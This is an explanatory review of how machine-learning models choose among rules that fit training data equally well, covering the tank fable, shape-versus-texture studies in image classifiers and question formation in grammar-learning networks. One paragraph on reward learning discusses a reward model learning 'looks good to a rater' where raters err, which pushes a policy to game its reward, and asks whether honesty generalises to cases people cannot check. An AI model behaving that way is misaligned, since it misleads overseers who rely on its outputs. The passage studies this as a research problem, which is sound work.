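# How models generalise when several rules fit the training data equally well

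## When the training data do not settle the rule

Machine learning fits a model to examples instead of writing out its behaviour by hand. The model, now usually a neural network, is a large formula with adjustable numbers called weights. It takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns an output, such as a label. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs match those in the examples. Generalisation is how the model then behaves on inputs outside the examples. A finite set of examples almost always fits more than one rule, and two rules that agree on every training example can give opposite answers on other inputs, where the model must still return an output.

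The standard illustration is a fable about tanks, of which Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus published an influential version in 1992. The army photographs a wood with tanks in it on a sunny day and the same wood without tanks on a cloudy day. It trains a network to separate the two sets, and the network also correctly sorts some photographs held out from each set. But it fails completely on new pictures taken in the same wood, because it had learned to tell a wood with shadows from a wood without them.

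This almost certainly never happened. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, a history of the story, collects versions that differ on the decade, whose tanks they were, and whether the tanks were photographed in sun or under cloud. It traces the story to a meeting in about 1963, where the computer scientist Edward Fredkin suggested from the audience that a network had merely learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. Nobody appears to have shown that he was right. *Detecting Tanks* (2015), which records a separate search, identifies a 1964 paper on tank recognition as a possible origin, but that paper reports no such failure. The story is therefore no evidence about networks, but it is still a good worked example because it involves only four kinds of picture.

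| Kind of picture | In the training set? | Answer under the rule "tank" | Answer under the rule "sunny" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tank, sunny day | Yes | Tank | Tank |
| Empty forest, cloudy day | Yes | No tank | No tank |
| Tank, cloudy day | No | Tank | No tank |
| Empty forest, sunny day | No | No tank | Tank |

Both rules score 100% in training. Holding some photographs back for a later check does not show which one the model learned, because those photographs come from the same two days. *Magical Categories* (Yudkowsky, 2008) tells the story with the weather reversed: a network trains on 100 of 200 photographs and gets all of the other 100 right, but does no better than chance on the Pentagon's own photographs. As the table shows, on an even mix of all four kinds of photograph, the "sunny" rule gets the first two kinds right and the last two wrong, so it scores 50%.

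### The general form

Let D be a set of training examples (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ), each an input with its labelled output. Two rules h₁ and h₂ are in a *tie* on D if h₁(xᵢ) = h₂(xᵢ) = yᵢ for every example and h₁(x) ≠ h₂(x) for at least one input x outside D. (If some labels in D are wrong, so that no sensible rule fits them all, the first condition is instead that both rules fit D equally well.) In a *disambiguating test*, we run the trained model on inputs where h₁ and h₂ differ and record which rule its answers match. For the tank network, these inputs are photographs of tanks on cloudy days and of empty forest on sunny days.

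Fresh data from the same source cannot replace such a test. If the source never produces an input on which the rules differ, the rules will score the same no matter how many new examples are added. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many different models that do about equally well on held-out data from the same source. A procedure that responds only to that score cannot identify the wanted model among them. *Predicting is not Understanding* concludes that, without further assumptions, a developer cannot use good scores on familiar data to decide which model to use on unfamiliar data.

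In the toy case, there are 2⁴ = 16 ways to sort the four kinds of picture into two classes. The training set fixes the answer for two kinds, which leaves 2² = 4 rules that fit. Besides "tank" and "sunny", there is "tank or sunny", which classifies both unseen kinds as yes, and "tank and sunny", which classifies both as no. A tester who tried only cloudy tanks could not distinguish "tank" from "tank or sunny".

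A test meant to show which rule a model has learned can separate only the rules that its designer has thought of. Kharitonov and Chaabouni (2021) trained small networks on four strings of nine letters, among them aaaabaaaa with the output b. The output could be the middle letter or the fifth letter, so they tested on strings of other lengths and found that transformers, the architecture behind most current language models, tended to output the middle letter. Wilson and Frank (2023), in *Inductive Bias Is in the Eye of the Beholder*, pointed out a third possible rule, which is to output the rarer letter. In the earlier test strings, the middle letter was always the rarer one. Wilson and Frank added strings such as abaaa, where the middle and fifth letters are both a and the rarer letter is b. Of 100 transformers trained from different random weights, 79 followed the rarer-letter rule on every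 test string, and none followed the middle-letter rule throughout.

### Why every learner needs a bias

Yudkowsky gives the counting argument for images. A 256-by-256 black-and-white picture has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible pictures and 2^(2^65,536) ways to sort them into yes and no. Each new labelled picture halves the number of sortings that remain, so any training set that anyone could collect would still leave an enormous number that fit it.

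Something other than the data must therefore favour one rule over another. In a classic 1980 definition quoted by Gordon and desJardins, Tom Mitchell called a bias "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from strict consistency with the examples. This is now usually called *inductive bias*. AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles, gives an everyday example. Someone records their energy level at various times over a couple of days, joins the points with straight lines, and extends the outermost lines in both directions. Between the points the lines are fairly accurate, and more records make them more so. Past the last point the line climbs or falls forever, while real energy goes up and down. More data will never fix this, because the error comes from using straight lines.

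In a neural network the bias comes from the architecture, the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the weights) and any earlier training. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell stars from moons, in effect a real version of the tank fable. The stars always sat at the top right or bottom left of the picture, and the moons, which were smaller, sat in the other two corners. The network could therefore tell them apart by shape, location or the number of white pixels. People typically go by shape, but the network went by location, and once the objects moved it did no better than guessing. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same small detectors across the whole image, could not have used location. But shape and pixel count would still have fitted its training data equally well.

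Sometimes training barely favours one rule over another. D'Amour and colleagues trained sets of models for computer vision, medical imaging, language and health records, varying only arbitrary choices such as the random seed, which determines a model's starting weights and other chance elements of training. The models in each set scored alike on held-out data but differently on tests aimed at particular weaknesses, so one successful training run is weak evidence about how the next will turn out.

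In current systems, earlier training may have a large effect on which rule a model learns. Developers begin with *pretraining*, which trains the model on a very large, broad collection of text or images. *Fine-tuning* then trains the same weights further on a smaller and more specific set of examples. In *reinforcement learning*, the model, called the *policy*, tries out actions, receives a score called a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. Where no simple program can calculate the score, developers train a second network, the *reward model*, on human judgements of outputs and use its scores to train the policy. Several rules can fit the training data equally well at any of these stages, and what a model learns in one stage is part of its bias in the next.

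*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* argues that a modern tank detector would be much less likely to classify photographs by the weather. Its developers would probably start with a network that had already learned to detect edges and shapes from a million varied photographs, then fine-tune it on a few hundred pictures of tanks. Routine preprocessing would also remove much of the difference in brightness. It also cites a demonstration in which covering a tank's treads affected an image classifier's output and covering the sky did not. That result is encouraging, but the classifier had not been trained on photographs of tanks in sun and forest under cloud, where the weather and the tanks would predict the labels equally well.

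### What "natural" can mean

Whether a model picked the natural rule depends on what "natural" means. In the sense that matters for most experiments, the *natural generalisation* is the rule that a person shown the same data would most likely infer. People also use "natural" in a different sense, for a rule that is simple to state in human concepts. The *intended generalisation* is the rule that the designer wanted.

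Suppose an army wants a network to find enemy tanks, but every tank in the training photographs happens to be an enemy tank in sunshine, and every photograph without a tank was taken under cloud. The rules "tank", "enemy tank" and "sunny" all fit these labels, and "sunny" is as easy to state as the other two. The designers intended "enemy tank", but a person who saw only the labelled photographs would probably infer "tank". New photographs taken under cloud would show which rule the network had learned. If it had learned "tank", it would pick out both friendly and enemy tanks; if "enemy tank", only the enemy ones; and if "sunny", neither. A network that learned "tank" would have generalised as a person would, yet it would still wrongly pick out friendly tanks. Since a more human-like learner would make the same mistake, the remedy is better photographs or a statement of what the photographs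 are for.

The human rule and the intended rule can also differ in real applications. Geirhos and colleagues remark that in medicine the aim may be to do better than human judgement, in which case copying the human rule would be a failure. The simpler rule may also differ from the intended one. Yudkowsky was criticising a 2001 proposal by Bill Hibbard that machines should learn to recognise human happiness from faces, voices and body language and then take it as their basic value. Photographs of smiles and frowns fit both the concept Hibbard had in mind and one that includes tiny molecular smiley faces, and "anything smile-shaped" is, if anything, easier to state. Yudkowsky concluded that the choice between such concepts depends on how the AI performs induction, while the correctness of the choice depends on what the people who supplied the labels care about, neither of which is in the data.

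Arbital's *Identifying ambiguous inductions* observes that a person in the network's position might notice the ambiguity in the tank pictures and ask about it. It proposes that a learner should detect when several concepts fit and ask its user to choose. One reply there objects that a moderately sophisticated reasoner could already predict what people would say about a new picture, so the open question is its motivation rather than its ability to infer the rule. A counter-reply is that a system still learning what a "user" is, or wants, cannot rely on that ability from the start. The objection looks stronger for capable language models than for the networks of the fable. But it mostly shifts the problem, since a model can represent the rule people would infer and still act on another, so a test to tell the rules apart has to examine what the model does.

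### Exact ties and near-ties

Real data seldom fit two rules equally well. Suppose that among 100 training photographs there is one tank under cloud, correctly labelled. The rule "tank" now gets 100 right and "sunny" gets 99. If the labeller had instead overlooked that tank and marked the photograph "no tank", the scores would swap. Both cases are *near-ties*, and a model that learns "sunny" in the second case has learned the rule that best fits its training labels.

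D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from cases where the data reward the unwanted rule. Their example of the latter is a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks reflected a doctor's judgement, perhaps based on information missing from the photograph, so the most accurate model for that dataset had to use them. They expect two identically trained models to share a defect that the data reward. If several rules fit the data equally well, the models can learn different ones. Such variation is therefore a useful sign of underspecification, but its absence is weak evidence against it, because a strong bias can lead almost every run to the same rule even on perfectly balanced data, as it did with Wilson and Frank's transformers.

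A learner may not choose the rule that fits the data best if its advantage is slight. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) describes a result from the theory of Bayesian inference, the updating of probabilities on evidence, in which a simpler but less accurate model can sometimes be preferred to a more accurate but more complex one. For example, a single photo of a tank on a cloudy day may not be enough to make a learner abandon the rule "sunny". Experiments in which the rules fit the data equally well are therefore valuable, because any preference between the rules then reflects the learner's bias.

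### How strong is the claim?

Neither Dreyfus and Dreyfus's argument nor Yudkowsky's implies the strongest version of the worry, that models never choose the natural rule. Dreyfus and Dreyfus came close in 1992, when they concluded from the tank story that a network must share the brain's size, architecture, initial connections and even socialisation to share the human sense of appropriate generalisation. Taken strictly, this is a condition for sharing that sense in general, and a network that fails it could still learn the human rule in a particular case. Yudkowsky's counting argument shows that the data are not enough to determine the rule, but it leaves open which rule a model with a given bias will choose.

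One clear counterexample would refute the claim that models never learn the natural rule when several rules fit the training data equally well. The competing rules must fit equally well, and a test must separate the natural rule from every plausible rival. The result must also hold across many random seeds, because a model that effectively chose between two rules at random would learn the natural one half the time. The counterexample would be very weak evidence about which rule a model would learn in another such case.

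A weaker claim is that models do not *reliably* choose the natural rule. Single successes do not refute this claim. Researchers would have to show that models choose the natural rule almost every time, across many kinds of ties between rules, including ties designed to make the model fail. The success rate required depends on what the model is for.

The optimistic claim is that models *usually* choose the natural rule when several fit the training data equally well. A fair sample of such ties in which models chose another rule more often than not would refute this, but a fair sample is hard to get because researchers tend to build ties where they expect trouble. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* leans towards the optimistic claim for image classifiers. It cites a 2011 test by Torralba and Efros in which an older, non-neural car classifier's accuracy fell from 57% to 36% on cars from another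 collection, a heavy loss but well short of collapse. Models can also usually choose the natural rule without doing so reliably. A model that resolves 95% of ties as a person would, each independently of the others, has about a 0.6% chance of doing so 100 times in a row.

This problem affects reward learning, which uses people's judgements of a model's behaviour to teach it what they want. A rater can check a short factual answer but may have no idea whether a long program hides a flaw, so the reward model must extend the rater's judgements from cases people can assess to cases they cannot. Where raters judge well, "good" and "looks good to a rater" fit the data equally well; where they make mistakes, the data favour the latter. *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* asks whether a system trained to answer honestly where people can check will also be honest where they cannot.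 If models usually extend judgements the way people would, labels on easy cases will help considerably with hard ones. If they do not, more labels on easy cases will not settle which rule the reward model learns, and training will push the policy towards whatever the reward model happens to score highly.

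## Image classifiers: shape, colour and texture

Image classifiers are useful for studying how models choose between rules that fit the training data equally well, because a researcher can change an object's colour or surface without changing its outline. People mostly name objects by shape, and do so from early childhood. Researchers have disagreed since 2018 about whether networks do the same, partly because they have measured several different things under the same name.

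### Ties in training and conflicts in testing

If every square in a training set is red and every circle is blue, shape and colour predict the label equally well, and the network's answer to a blue square shows which rule it learned. In a cue-conflict test, a researcher takes a network already trained on ordinary photographs and shows it a picture such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. The answer "cat" or "elephant" shows which feature wins when the two disagree, but nobody chose the training photographs to support both features equally. A cat's outline changes with its pose and can be hidden behind furniture, while its fur looks much the same throughout, so fur may predict the label "cat" better than the outline does. A network that answers "elephant" may therefore have learned the rule that fits its data best.

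Researchers also run suppression tests, blurring an image's texture or scrambling its shapes to measure how much accuracy the network loses. In decoding, they train a simple classifier to predict a feature from the network's internal activations. If this succeeds, the network represents the feature, but it may not use it to classify images.

### The cat with elephant skin

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made the best-known cue-conflict pictures for *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They used style transfer, which repaints one image with the surface patterns of another, to make 1,280 pictures from 160 photographs of objects and 48 of textures. People and four convolutional networks then sorted the pictures into 16 categories. The networks had trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

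The shape bias is n_s / (n_s + n_t), where n_s is the number of answers that match the shape's category and n_t is the number that match the texture's. It excludes answers that match neither. The shape bias was 95.9% for people and 22.1% for ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network. The other three networks scored between 17.2% and 42.9%.

The training photographs explain much of this gap. Geirhos and colleagues tested a modified ResNet-50 that could only use patches nine pixels wide, too small to show an object's outline. It still had the right label among its top five guesses for 70.0% of ImageNet photographs, against 92.9% for the full network. A network could therefore score well on ImageNet without learning shape. The researchers then repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label. When they trained and tested the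 patch network on these pictures, its score fell to 10.0%. An ordinary ResNet-50 trained on the repainted pictures had a shape bias of 81%.

Since the architecture was the same, the researchers concluded that the texture bias came from ImageNet, not the network's design. The 2018 result is therefore good evidence about what those networks learned from ImageNet, but much weaker evidence about what they would learn if shape and texture predicted the labels equally well.

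### Was it really texture?

The size and even the direction of the bias depend on the test. *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (Tartaglini, Vong and Lake, 2022) used a procedure closer to the ones psychologists use with children. Most of the models tested showed a robust shape bias on pictures with clean backgrounds.

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025), Burgert, Stoll and colleagues pointed out that the texture in the original pictures also filled the background, so it covered more of the image than the shape did. The people in the 2018 experiment had also answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have biased them towards shape. Burgert and colleagues instead ran a suppression test with 20 people and 12 networks. They cut each photograph into a grid and shuffled the pieces, using a 3-by-3 grid to disrupt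 overall shape and a 6-by-6 grid to disrupt local shape. To suppress texture, they smoothed surfaces with a filter that mostly spares edges. The table gives the share of original accuracy that remained.

| | 3-by-3 shuffle | 6-by-6 shuffle | Texture smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% |
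| Vision transformer (ViT) | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% |
| CLIP, a ViT trained on images with text | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% |

Disrupting local shape reduced the basic ResNet-50's performance far more than removing texture did. Burgert and colleagues concluded that convolutional networks have no inherent texture bias and rely mainly on local shape.

Jiang, Luo and colleagues replied in July 2026 with *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*. Cutting a photograph into 36 pieces may destroy more of what identifies the object than smoothing it does. If so, a larger loss of accuracy is weak evidence of reliance on shape. The researchers therefore tried to compare equal amounts of damage. They described each picture with a fixed set of hand-designed measurements and calculated J, the spread between categories divided by the spread within them. The damage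 done by an alteration is then 1 − J(altered)/J(clean), which is zero if the categories remain as easy to separate as before. At similar levels of damage, all five convolutional networks they tested lost more accuracy from blurred texture than from distorted shape.

This supports the original texture finding, but Jiang and colleagues also changed the alterations. They warped the pictures smoothly instead of shuffling pieces, as Burgert and colleagues had, and they used an ordinary blur, which softens edges more than the earlier filter did. In their pilot test, before they matched the alterations for damage, the blur already hurt four of the five networks more than the warping did. Much of the disagreement may therefore come from the choice of alterations.

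*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) criticised both the 2018 pictures and the shape-bias score. People often disagreed about which textures the pictures contained. Their agreement was only 0.29 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The shape-bias score also does not show how well a network recognises either feature. A network that correctly names 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same shape bias, 80%, as one that correctly names 80% and 20%.

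Kim and colleagues' replacement test shows shape and texture in separate pictures and records how highly the network ranks the right label among all its classes. On a scale where 0.5 means no preference, ResNet-50's texture preference was 0.49 on this test and 0.77 on the old one. The new figure partly reflects the choice of classes, since Kim and colleagues picked ten that people recognise by shape and ten by texture. Because the test measures how well a network recognises each feature alone, it may not predict which one the network would follow if the two conflicted in the same picture.

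### Augmentation, captions and scale

Training clearly affects which cues a network uses, whichever test is right about the older networks. Data augmentation, or training on altered copies of the pictures, is the best-supported influence. Kim and colleagues compared 32 versions of ResNet-50 that differed only in how they had been trained. The networks shifted towards shape when they were trained on repainted pictures, distorted textures, or blended and masked images. They also did so with contrastive learning, which trains a network to represent altered copies of a picture alike. Burgert and colleagues suggest that stronger augmentation and longer training explain why the modern ResNet-50 in their table kept 62% of its accuracy after the finer shuffle, while the basic one kept 28%.

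Training on images with text is also associated with more human-like results. Burgert and colleagues found that CLIP, which learns to match pictures with their captions, came closest to people in their test. They suggest that captions make a network rely more on what a picture depicts and less on low-level detail. Captions do not seem necessary for a shape preference, though. Kim and colleagues found one in every OpenCLIP and DINOv2 model they tested, and DINOv2 trains on images alone.

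The effect of scale is harder to isolate. These newer models differ from the 2018 networks in size, amount of training data and training method, so any of these could explain their shape preference.

### When the features really tie

In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) trained networks on synthetic pictures in which two features each predicted the label perfectly, then tested how well they could decode each feature from the trained networks. One feature was always much easier to decode than the other. In AlexNet, which the 2018 study also tested, colour was easier to decode than shape, and shape was easier to decode than texture. The less decodable feature was sometimes harder to decode than in an untrained network, so training had partly suppressed information that was useful for the task.

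The preference for shape over texture is the opposite of what the 2018 study found. If a person would also have gone by shape, this preference is evidence against the claim that networks never favour the natural feature. The evidence is indirect, because decoding measures what a network represents and not how it answers. The preference for colour over shape supports the claim, because people tend to apply a name they have learned to new objects of similar shape.

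How abstract a feature is may also matter. *Feature selection of neural networks is skewed towards the less abstract cue* (2019) describes a similar experiment on synthetic images in which both a symbol and a simpler pattern indicated the class. The networks tended to rely on the less abstract cue.

### Rules and remembered examples

Even when we know which feature a network favours, we do not know how it combines that feature with others. *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems* (Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths, 2022) presents a protocol that measures which feature a network favours separately from how it combines features. A *rule-based* learner uses the fewest features that separate the categories, while an *exemplar-based* learner compares a new item with remembered examples on all their features.

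The illustration has two made-up categories, "dax" and "fep". Colour determines the label, and shape is irrelevant. Each learner learns from one of three training sets and must then label a green circle, which is not in any of the sets.

| Training set | Labelled "dax" | Labelled "fep" | Rule-based answer | Exemplar-based answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cue conflict | Green diamonds | Purple circles | Depends on favoured feature | Depends on favoured feature |
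| Zero shot | Green diamonds | Purple diamonds | Dax | Dax |
| Partial exposure | Green diamonds | Purple diamonds, purple circles | Dax | Undecided |

Here "cue conflict" refers to a training set in which colour and shape predict the label equally well. Under partial exposure, diamonds appear with both labels, so shape alone no longer fits, and a rule-based learner goes by colour. An exemplar-based learner favours neither label for the green circle, which resembles the green diamonds in colour and the purple circles in shape. The partial-exposure set still leaves a tie between the rules "green" and "green and diamond-shaped", which both fit every training example but classify the green circle differently.

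Let A be the share of test items that a model labels correctly, which in the illustration means by colour. Dasgupta and colleagues define two measures:

- feature-level bias = A(cue conflict) − 0.5
- exemplar bias = A(zero shot) − A(partial exposure)

A feature-level bias of zero means the model favours neither feature. The exemplar bias is the accuracy lost when the training set also includes purple circles, which a rule based on colour already labels correctly.

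They applied this to film reviews, with sentiment as the relevant feature and the word "film" as the irrelevant one. In the cue-conflict set, every training review of one sentiment contained the word and no review of the other did. They tested a small language network on reviews of the second sentiment that contained "film". It got 19.7% right, so it had mostly learned the word, and its feature-level bias was about −0.3. When no training review contained "film", it got 84% right. When the word appeared in half the training reviews of one sentiment and in none of the other, accuracy fell to 30.1%, for an exemplar bias of 0.54. The network could learn sentiment, but it also used the word whenever the word helped predict sentiment.

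They found a similar pattern in photographs of faces, using ResNets of various sizes and six pairs of attributes. Some attributes, such as "male", were easier to learn than others, such as "high cheekbones". Partial exposure never gave reliably better results than zero shot, and it gave worse results even after the researchers controlled for how easily the networks learned each attribute. They therefore call standard networks "feature-biased and exemplar-based".

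Less varied training data can therefore give better results. A small ResNet trained without images of blond men correctly classified them as male 60% of the time when its training set included blonde women, and 75% of the time when it didn't.

Partial exposure may lower accuracy more because it leaves out one combination of the two features than because the network follows the correlation this creates between them. Dasgupta and colleagues tested another training set with the same correlation, 0.58, but with some examples of the missing combination, and the drop in accuracy disappeared. Those examples distinguish the simple rule from the combined one.

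These experiments included no human participants. The expectation that people would go by shape in the tie and by colour under partial exposure comes from earlier psychology research, which has also found that people use remembered examples. Being exemplar-based therefore doesn't by itself make a network unlike a person.

### What counts as human-like

Qiu and Leong (2026), in *Feature, Alignment, and Supervision in Category Learning*, compared children with a convolutional network. They taught six made-up categories, each defined by size, shape or pattern, to 24 children aged five to seven. For each category, a child saw six pairs of objects, and the experimenter labelled one, three or all six pairs. The child then picked out the category's members from 12 new objects. The researchers trained a ResNet-18 on the same kinds of pairs, using 20 random seeds. In closely matched pairs, contrasting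 objects differed only in the defining feature, while in loosely matched pairs they differed in other ways too. The table gives the mean share correct, with children first and the network second.

| Defining feature | Pairs | 1 label | 3 labels | 6 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Close | 69% / 91% | 88% / 90% | 100% / 90% |
| Shape | Close | 100% / 53% | 96% / 69% | 96% / 80% |
| Pattern | Close | 100% / 68% | 94% / 87% | 100% / 90% |
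| Size | Loose | 56% / 100% | 62% / 100% | 48% / 100% |
| Shape | Loose | 79% / 60% | 94% / 53% | 90% / 60% |
| Pattern | Loose | 81% / 72% | 73% / 98% | 82% / 93% |

Size was the hardest feature for the children to learn, and shape was the hardest for the network. The experiment had a correct answer and did not make two features fit equally well, so it compared how easily each learner picks up a feature. The comparison was not entirely even. For unlabelled pairs, the experimenter told the children only to look, while the network received a signal indicating whether the two objects belonged to the same category. The children, however, had years of experience with objects and their names, and Qiu and Leong leave the effect of pretraining the network to future work.

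As with the tank photographs, a model can generalise in a human-like way and still be wrong. With loosely matched pairs and all six labels, children scored 48% on size, so a network that reproduced their biases accurately would be a poor choice for sorting objects by size.

*Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks* (Demircan, Saanum and colleagues, 2024) takes another approach, testing whether 86 pretrained networks can predict people's choices, including their mistakes. In one task, 91 people sorted 120 photographs as gifts for two dinosaurs with opposite tastes. The hidden rule depended on how metallic, food-related or animal-related the object was. In the other task, 82 people made 60 choices between two photographs that carried different rewards. No photograph appeared twice, so people had to generalise from the start.

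For each network, the researchers trained a simple linear model on its internal representations, using only the pictures a participant had already seen, and used the linear model's estimates to predict that participant's next choice. Most networks predicted choices better than chance. CLIP models took the top seven places in the sorting task and the top six in the reward task. In the sorting task, 14 CLIP models predicted people's choices better than the features that defined the categories did, which suggests that these models captured something about people's errors.

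Larger networks predicted choices better (rank correlation 0.48), as did those trained on more images (0.52). CLIP models tend to be larger and trained on more images, but Demircan and colleagues report that training data could not fully explain their lead. Networks that other researchers had adjusted to match human judgements showed no consistent improvement.

This gives some support to the view that broad pretraining, especially on images with text, gives networks features that people also use. However, the hidden rules somewhat favoured such networks, because the rules came from dimensions that earlier researchers had built to predict human judgements of similarity. The linear model also received feedback after every picture, which gradually ruled out competing rules. CLIP's representations make human-like learning easier, but this result doesn't show how a classifier built on them would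 choose between rules that fit all its training data equally well.

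## Grammar learners: sentence structure or word order

Linguists have studied for decades how children learn to form English questions, and they largely agree on which rule people end up with. This gives English questions an advantage over pictures for studying ties between rules. Two rules fit simple sentences equally well, one based on sentence structure and one on word order alone.

### Two ways to form a question

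An auxiliary is a helping verb such as "does", "can" or "will". To turn "The newt does swim" into a question, an English speaker moves the auxiliary to the front: "Does the newt swim?" A learner who had seen only sentences like this could have picked up either of two rules:

- Structural (or hierarchical) rule: move the auxiliary of the main clause.
- Linear rule: move the first auxiliary in the sentence.

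The two rules give different results for "The newt that does sleep does swim". The first "does" belongs to the relative clause "that does sleep", which describes the newt, and the second belongs to the main clause, "The newt does swim".

| Sentence | Structural rule | Linear rule |
|---|---|---|
| The newt does swim. | Does the newt swim? | Does the newt swim? |
| The newt does see the yak that does sleep. | Does the newt see the yak that does sleep? | Does the newt see the yak that does sleep? |
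| The newt that does sleep does swim. | Does the newt that does sleep swim? | Does the newt that sleep does swim? |
| The newt that doesn't sleep does swim. | Does the newt that doesn't sleep swim? | Doesn't the newt that sleep does swim? |

In the third row, both questions start with "Does", so a tester has to read past the first word to see which rule produced each one. Small networks often garble the rest of the question, so researchers usually score only the first word and test on sentences like the one in the last row, which has two different auxiliaries.

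### Why the structural rule counts as the human one

Adult speakers of English follow the structural rule. Noam Chomsky argued that children learn it with almost no help from the data, since they rarely hear a sentence that distinguishes the two rules. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) cites Legate and Yang's estimate that such sentences make up less than 0.1% of those adults address to children. Chomsky concluded that people have an innate bias towards rules based on structure. Linguists call this the argument from the poverty of the stimulus.

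Children's mistakes also point to the structural rule. In a 1987 study, Crain and Nakayama found that children often put the main auxiliary at the front but also leave it in its old place, as in "Could his newt who can giggle could swim?" The child wrongly repeats "could" but has picked the right auxiliary to put at the front.

Some linguists dispute the argument. Pullum and Scholz replied in 2002 that children do hear sentences that distinguish the two rules. Others attribute children's preference for the structural rule to simplicity, statistical patterns or meaning rather than innate knowledge of grammar. These disputes are mostly about why children have this preference, not whether they do. But children learn from a whole language, spoken with intonation in situations they can see, while a network's training set may have a vocabulary of about 70 words. It is less clear what someone who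 knew no English would infer from such a set.

### Networks trained from scratch

McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2018), in *Revisiting the poverty of the stimulus*, trained 1,200 recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time and update an internal state after each word. They used six architectures and two small artificial fragments of English, with 100 random starting points for each combination. A marker at the end of each of the 120,000 training sentences showed whether to copy it or turn it into a question. Sentences with a relative clause on the subject, such as "My walrus that will eat can giggle", appeared only in the copying task. The networks were therefore exposed to such sentences, but both rules fitted every question in training.

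On new sentences of the kinds seen in training, five of the six architectures got over 94% of outputs exactly right. On the withheld questions, only one architecture, the gated recurrent unit (GRU) with attention, strongly favoured the main auxiliary. Attention lets a network look back at earlier words. Without it, the GRU chose the first auxiliary nearly every time. So did most networks of another common design, the LSTM, although one LSTM with attention chose the main auxiliary nearly every time.

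Scoring only the first word makes the models' behaviour look more human than it was. Across the 100 GRUs with attention, only 3% of the outputs put the main auxiliary at the front and deleted it from its old place, as the structural rule requires. Another 21% put it at the front but deleted nothing, as children often do. The most common pattern, at 24%, put the main auxiliary at the front but deleted the other auxiliary, giving questions like "Could his newt who giggle could swim?" Crain and Nakayama never observed a child making this mistake.

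Even the networks that followed the linear rule contained the necessary information, since McCoy and colleagues could train simple classifiers to identify the main auxiliary from the internal states of all the GRUs and LSTMs. Like the image classifiers, these networks could represent a feature without using it.

A network that moves the right auxiliary might still not favour structural rules in general. *Does syntax need to grow on trees?* (McCoy, Frank and Linzen, 2020) therefore added a second task, in which the network changes sentences from past to present tense. "My zebra by the yaks swam" becomes "My zebra by the yaks swims" if the verb agrees with its subject, but "swim" if it agrees with the nearest noun. Both rules again fitted all the training data. The table gives the median share of structural answers over 100 runs for some of the networks.

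| Network | Questions | Tense |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM, no attention | 2% | 4% |
| GRU, no attention | 1% | 4% |
| GRU, attention by position | 78% | 0% |
| GRU, attention by content | 17% | 0% |
| Simple recurrent network, attention by content | 64% | 0% |
| Tree-based GRU, correct sentence trees | 99% | 94% |
| Tree-based GRU, same branching for every sentence | 5% | 7% |

The two word-by-word networks that mostly moved the main auxiliary when forming questions still made the verb agree with the nearest noun. A general preference for sentence structure over word order therefore cannot explain their success with questions. Details with no obvious link to grammar also affected the results. For example, keeping an LSTM's internal values within fixed limits raised its score on questions from 5% to 43%.

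Only the tree-based network with correct trees chose the structural rule on both tasks. It combined words in the order given by a diagram of each sentence's grammar. When the researchers trained it on data that supported only the linear rule for questions, it learned that rule perfectly, so its design did not force it to choose the structural rule. But the researchers had supplied much of the relevant structure in advance. The result therefore shows that developers can build in a human-like bias, but it is only weak evidence about whether a network would acquire one unaided.

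Later work suggests that a network can learn the structural rule without the diagrams. *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks* (2025) describes networks with an added memory that returns the most recently stored item first, which suits clauses nested inside other clauses. After training on plain strings of words, some of these networks followed the structural rule clearly more often than the word-order rule, and they often produced the whole question correctly.

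### How pretraining changes the preference

In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tested how the amount of pretraining affects which rule a model learns when several fit its training data equally well. They pretrained 12 versions of RoBERTa, a transformer that learns by filling in missing words, on 1 million to 1 billion words each. They also tested the public version, which was pretrained on roughly 30 billion words.

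They then fine-tuned each model on 20 classification tasks, each pairing one of four linguistic features with one of five surface features. In one task, for instance, every sentence labelled 1 had a main verb ending in "-ing" and contained the word "the", while sentences labelled 0 had neither. The test sentences had one feature but not the other. They scored the answers from 1, for a model that always followed the linguistic rule, to −1, for one that always followed the surface rule. If both labels are equally common in the test and in the model's answers, a model that follows the linguistic rule 75% of the time scores 0.5.

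When only one feature fitted the labels, nearly all the models could learn it, although those pretrained on less than 100 million words learned two grammatical features poorly. When a surface rule and a linguistic rule fitted equally well, every model pretrained on 1 billion words or fewer mostly followed the surface rule. Only the public RoBERTa favoured linguistic rules with any consistency, and it still often followed the surface rule. Warstadt and colleagues concluded that models learn to represent linguistic features long before they learn to prefer them.

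They also measured how strong each preference was by replacing a few training examples with ones that only the linguistic rule fitted. Models with more pretraining generally needed fewer of these examples to switch to the linguistic rule, even when they still preferred the surface rule without them. The models pretrained on 1 billion words switched when the examples made up between 0.1% and 0.3% of the training set. Those pretrained on 10 million or 100 million words needed between 0.3% and 1%, and those pretrained on 1 million never fully switched. In one task, public RoBERTa needed only 10 such examples in 10,000.

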